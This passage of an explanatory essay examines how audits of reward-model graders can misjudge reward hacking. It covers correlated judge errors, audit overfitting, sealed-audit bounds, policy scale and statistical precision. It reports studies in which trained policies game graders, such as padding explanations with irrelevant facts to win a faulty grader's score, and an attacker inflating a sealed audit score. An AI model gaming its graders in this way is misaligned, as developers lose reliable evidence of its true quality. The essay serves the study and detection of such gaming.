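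Even when dropout works, it is like drawing each year's test from a published bank of questions instead of writing new ones. The policy eventually trains on every criterion in the rubric and gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

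## When would such an audit give the wrong answer?

A school-style audit can pass a bad grader or fail a good one. It passes a bad grader if the audit panel rewards the same faults, if developers have tuned the grader to the audit, or if the trial training didn't optimize hard enough to expose the faults. It fails a good grader if the audit measures something the developer never wanted, or if noise hides a real gain. Noise and repeated use mostly make the audit more expensive. The other problems can limit what the audit shows however much is spent on it, because people can't always judge the answers themselves, and a trial can't show how the grader would work on a stronger policy than the one trained.

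### Faults that the grader and the panel share

Mahmoud and colleagues took their three panel judges from three different companies, hoping the judges would make different mistakes. But language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing panel members with better models could therefore make the panel's remaining mistakes more alike.

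The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the marker, because their wrong answers were accepted when they matched the marker's own. An audit panel is usually more capable than the policy it checks, so it may overrate the policy too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared error into a number of independent judges:

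effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

When nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On answer pairs from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to 2.0 votes. When all nine gave the same verdict on the sentence task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous questions don't explain much of the correlation, because the nine were equivalent to only 2.7 votes even where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of three judges is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes.

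Mixing model families helped very little in Kohli's tests, where the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. It helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, where the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the study's 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

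Combining several reward models has the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles were harder to game than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but that policies could still exploit errors all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a large enough ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces gaming, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may share errors.

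An audit underestimates inflation when its panel shares the grader's errors. Suppose training raises the grader's score by 0.30, of which 0.10 is real improvement and 0.20 is false. If the panel credits a fraction s of the false part, the audit measures a gain of 0.10 + 0.20 × s.

| False gain that the panel also credits | Audit gain | Measured inflation | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
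| 40% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Shared error can also make the audit rank graders in the wrong order. Suppose a second grader's score also rises by 0.30, with 0.20 of it real, and the panel rejects all of the false part. Its transfer share is 0.67, lower than the first grader's 0.87 in the third row, even though the second grader produced twice as much real improvement. The published error correlations can't supply a value for s, because they come from unoptimized answers.

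An audit can share a grader's blind spot even if it contains no language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with about four billion parameters to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program identified the facts that determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. One of their deliberately faulty graders checked only that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The model trained against it learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, which the grader ignored. By the end of training, the faulty grader scored the explanations at 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

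The researchers then tested the trained models on real, published access policies. The padded model got the highest overall score, 0.779, so a developer who used that score as an audit would have picked this gamed model. It cited nearly every fact, which the scoring formula favoured on those policies, but its precision, the share of cited facts that mattered, tied for the lowest.

### What independent labels cost

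The best reply is to have people label some of the answers, or to use tasks where a program can check the result. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, but the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies. That check was an agreement score on answers not optimized for the grader, so it has the weakness the audit is supposed to fix. The labels need to cover answers from the end of each trial run.

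Checking five graders at three levels of pressure, with 200 comparisons at each level, takes 3,000 human judgments, or 500 hours of work if an expert spends ten minutes on each. Model judges can reduce the number of human judgments, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no statistical correction can cut the true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. The saving could be larger when a panel of much stronger models judges a small policy.

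People share blind spots too. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the model panels but still well short of full independence. People can also share the grader's fault, as when users' ratings probably encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. Checkable outcomes avoid this, but few tasks have them. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute true quality because their rules covered a finite list of 124,416 possible situations. Nobody can make such a list for medical advice or an essay. Shared blind spots therefore only make an audit more work where experts or programs can recognize a good answer, but they limit what it can detect everywhere else.

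### When developers choose graders by the audit

Once developers pick graders by their audit results, the audit becomes a target too, and luck alone can make the chosen grader look better than it is. If 100 graders are equally good and each audit gain has a standard error of 0.02, the winner will appear about 0.05 better than average. If the developer then makes variants of the winner and tests them on the same items, the overestimate grows with every round. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeatedly reusing a held-out data set in this way can easily lead to overfitting it. They offer a method for reusing such a set safely, based on differential privacy, which limits how much a released result can depend on any single item.

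In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (June 2026), Mittal and Gupta proved a limit on how far such a score can mislead. They consider an agent that gains reward when its prediction error falls and loses reward when it rises. The error is measured on a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent can't inspect or alter. If the error goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and down to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, the overall improvement, so the agent can't gain extra reward by getting worse and then recovering.

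A real audit has a finite number of items, n, which adds some error:

apparent improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

Δ is the largest difference, over every model the agent could become, between its error on those items and its error on all possible items. The bound contains one Δ for the start of training and one for the end, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps. If there are N possible models and scores run from 0 to 1, then with 95% probability

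Δ ≤ √(log(40N) / 2n)

Five graders, three levels of pressure and three random seeds give 45 trained policies. With 2,000 audit items, the budget for false improvement, 2Δ, is 0.087. It rises only to 0.13 for a million policies, so adding candidates has little effect. Reducing the budget for the 45 policies to 0.03 takes many more items, about 17,000. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors would be smaller.

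Mittal and Gupta also show how the protection fails. In one experiment, an attacker never saw the 200 audit items but could request 8,000 scores and adjust its model after each. The model's apparent improvement exceeded its improvement on fresh items by 3.24, while the calculated budget was 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. The theorem still holds, but the feedback let the attacker reach models for which the true Δ was larger than the calculation assumed. Scoring each request on a fresh sample of items reduced the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores or releasing only one score eliminated it. With 3,200 items or more, the attack never exceeded the budget.

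The guarantee requires that the audit stays fixed and sealed, that losses count as well as gains, and that the possible models are limited in variety. A large neural network can break the last condition by memorizing the items, which makes the bound useless. The experiments used small grid puzzles rather than reward models. A developer comparing a few graders applies much less pressure than the attacker did, so a large secret test with few released scores should be enough, though the developer will have to write new items when the old ones leak.

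Sealing the items doesn't protect against a grader that imitates the panel. If developers train graders on the panel's verdicts, the graders can inherit its faults and still get a high transfer share on any number of fresh items. Something similar happened with the judge that learned from a gold grader's written reasoning. Policies trained against that judge also fooled the gold grader. Mittal and Gupta say that their guarantee doesn't certify that an audit measures everything people care about.

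### A stronger policy or a longer run

The same grader can do very different amounts of harm. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their padding experiment with other models, software and numerical precision. The faulty grader overrated the explanations by 0.14 to 0.31 every time. They measured the damage as how far the policy ended below one trained with the exact grader. It averaged 0.218 in the original set-up but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten replications. They tested several possible reasons for the difference, but none accounted for it.

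An audit that uses only a weak starting policy could miss the harm a grader does to a more competent one. Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini started with a score of 0.672, and the damage was 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero. After more preliminary training, the model started at 0.764 and the damage rose to 0.087.

Studies disagree on whether more capable policies game their graders more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned higher rewards while doing worse at the real task, in some cases with a sudden decline once capability passed a threshold. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gap between the grader's score and the gold score was almost the same for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar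 rise in exploitation at three policy sizes. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found less gaming among more capable models, though it never disappeared. A stronger policy is better both at the task and at finding flaws in the grader, and which ability matters more probably depends on how hard the task is.

The evidence on longer tasks is less divided, although it comes from one benchmark. *SpecBench* measured a worst gap of 21 percentage points for coding tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. Task length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the typical relationship was much weaker than these extremes suggest.

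The audit's result can also depend on the training recipe. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate, model size, number of answers per prompt and order of the prompts all affected when gaming began. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), policies trained on a fifth of the prompts learned to game the grader sooner. A trial that uses fewer prompts to save money may therefore make a grader look worse than it would in the full run.

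An audit should therefore report a curve of real gain against optimization pressure, not a single number. How far along the curve a grader stays useful depends partly on its training data. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule under which ten times as much preference data allows K, the permitted drift, to increase by log 10, or about 2.3. In best-of-n selection, where K is close to log n − 1, this means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

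The developer can reduce the uncertainty by auditing with the real policy and continuing each trial past the planned stopping point, but this takes a lot of compute. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a seven-billion-parameter policy used 16 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours. Their 32-billion-parameter run used about 3,070. Testing five graders with three seeds each would take about 8,600 chip-hours at the smaller size and 46,000 at the larger. Even then, the result would not cover a stronger policy trained later, and the sudden declines that Pan and colleagues found make it unsafe to extend the curve beyond the tested range.

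### Real differences that aren't gaming

An audit may reject a grader that worked as intended. Suppose a developer wants a policy that checks drug doses, and training raises its dosing score by 0.20. If the audit covers medical advice in general and its score rises by only 0.04, the transfer share is 0.04/0.20, or 0.20, even though the gain in dosing may be real. Phelps defended school tests on similar grounds, arguing that parents want their children to learn one curriculum well.

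Writing down the target before training settles many of these cases. Reporting each quality separately settles more, because it distinguishes qualities that failed to improve from those that got worse. If the policy's dosing improved but it now omits warnings about drug interactions, the developer has traded one quality for another. Whether the trade was worth it depends on what the policy is for, so it can't be settled by an audit.

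A large gap between two scores doesn't prove harm either. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a grader that used an outdated copy of the access rules with one rule missing. In two runs, it ended up scoring the policy's explanations 0.31 and 0.38 below their true quality. The policies still reached 0.875 and 0.840, close to the 0.838 and 0.905 reached by the two policies trained with the exact grader. The outdated grader scored the explanations too low but ranked them nearly correctly, and training depends mainly on the ranking. The size of the gap would have suggested rejecting this grader, even though the audit gain would have shown that it worked.

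Measuring agreement again after training can produce a different false alarm. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied graders that check one requirement out of several. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the right format, and a grader checks the format perfectly. The researchers measured such graders by AUC, the probability that a grader scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. For the perfect format checker,

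AUC = 1 − q/2

where q is the share of failed answers that have the right format. Before training, q was 0.16 and the AUC was 0.92. Training taught the policy the format, so nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format. With q at 0.96, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing, although the checker was still perfect.

Acting on this alarm can make a good checker worse. In tests on software for analysing heart signals, Cieślak and Łubiński started with a checker that detected violations of speed and memory limits perfectly. When they retrained it on the trained policy's outputs, labelled by overall success, its AUC for detecting violations fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they used the correct labels and added examples from the untrained policy, which still broke the limits often.

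A developer can instead measure a checker only on the failures it is meant to catch, but these become rare as the policy improves. Labeling about log(4/δ) / (ε² × (1 − q)) failed answers is enough to estimate the checker's accuracy on those failures to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 520 labels at the format checker's original q and 11,000 after training. Saving failures from the untrained policy avoids most of this labeling.

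### How precise is the average gap?

The gap between a grader's gain and an audit's gain on one prompt is mostly noise, like the gap for one student in New York. An average over many prompts can still be precise. Its standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of prompts and s the standard deviation of the gap from prompt to prompt:

s² = s_G² + s_A² − 2 × r × s_G × s_A

Here s_G and s_A are the standard deviations of the two gains, and r is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 0.25 and r is 0.5, then s is also 0.25. With 300 prompts, the standard error is 0.014, so a measured inflation of 0.10 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. A higher correlation makes individual gaps less reliable but their average more precise. If r were 0.75, the standard error would fall to 0.010.

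This margin covers only the choice of prompts, and another training run might give a different policy. Arunkumar and colleagues trained two policies with the exact grader, changing only the random seed, and the policies scored 0.838 and 0.905 on the same 96 test cases. Each score had a standard error of less than 0.02, so the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Seeds mattered less in the replications, where all seven repeated comparisons agreed to within two standard errors.

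With k runs per grader, the standard error becomes

√(s_run² / k + s² / n)

where s_run is the standard deviation of the average gap between runs. If s_run is 0.04, a single run with 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.043, and adding more prompts can never bring it below 0.04. Four runs reduce it to 0.025. Even then, two graders would have to differ in inflation by about 0.07 before the developer could confidently tell them apart.
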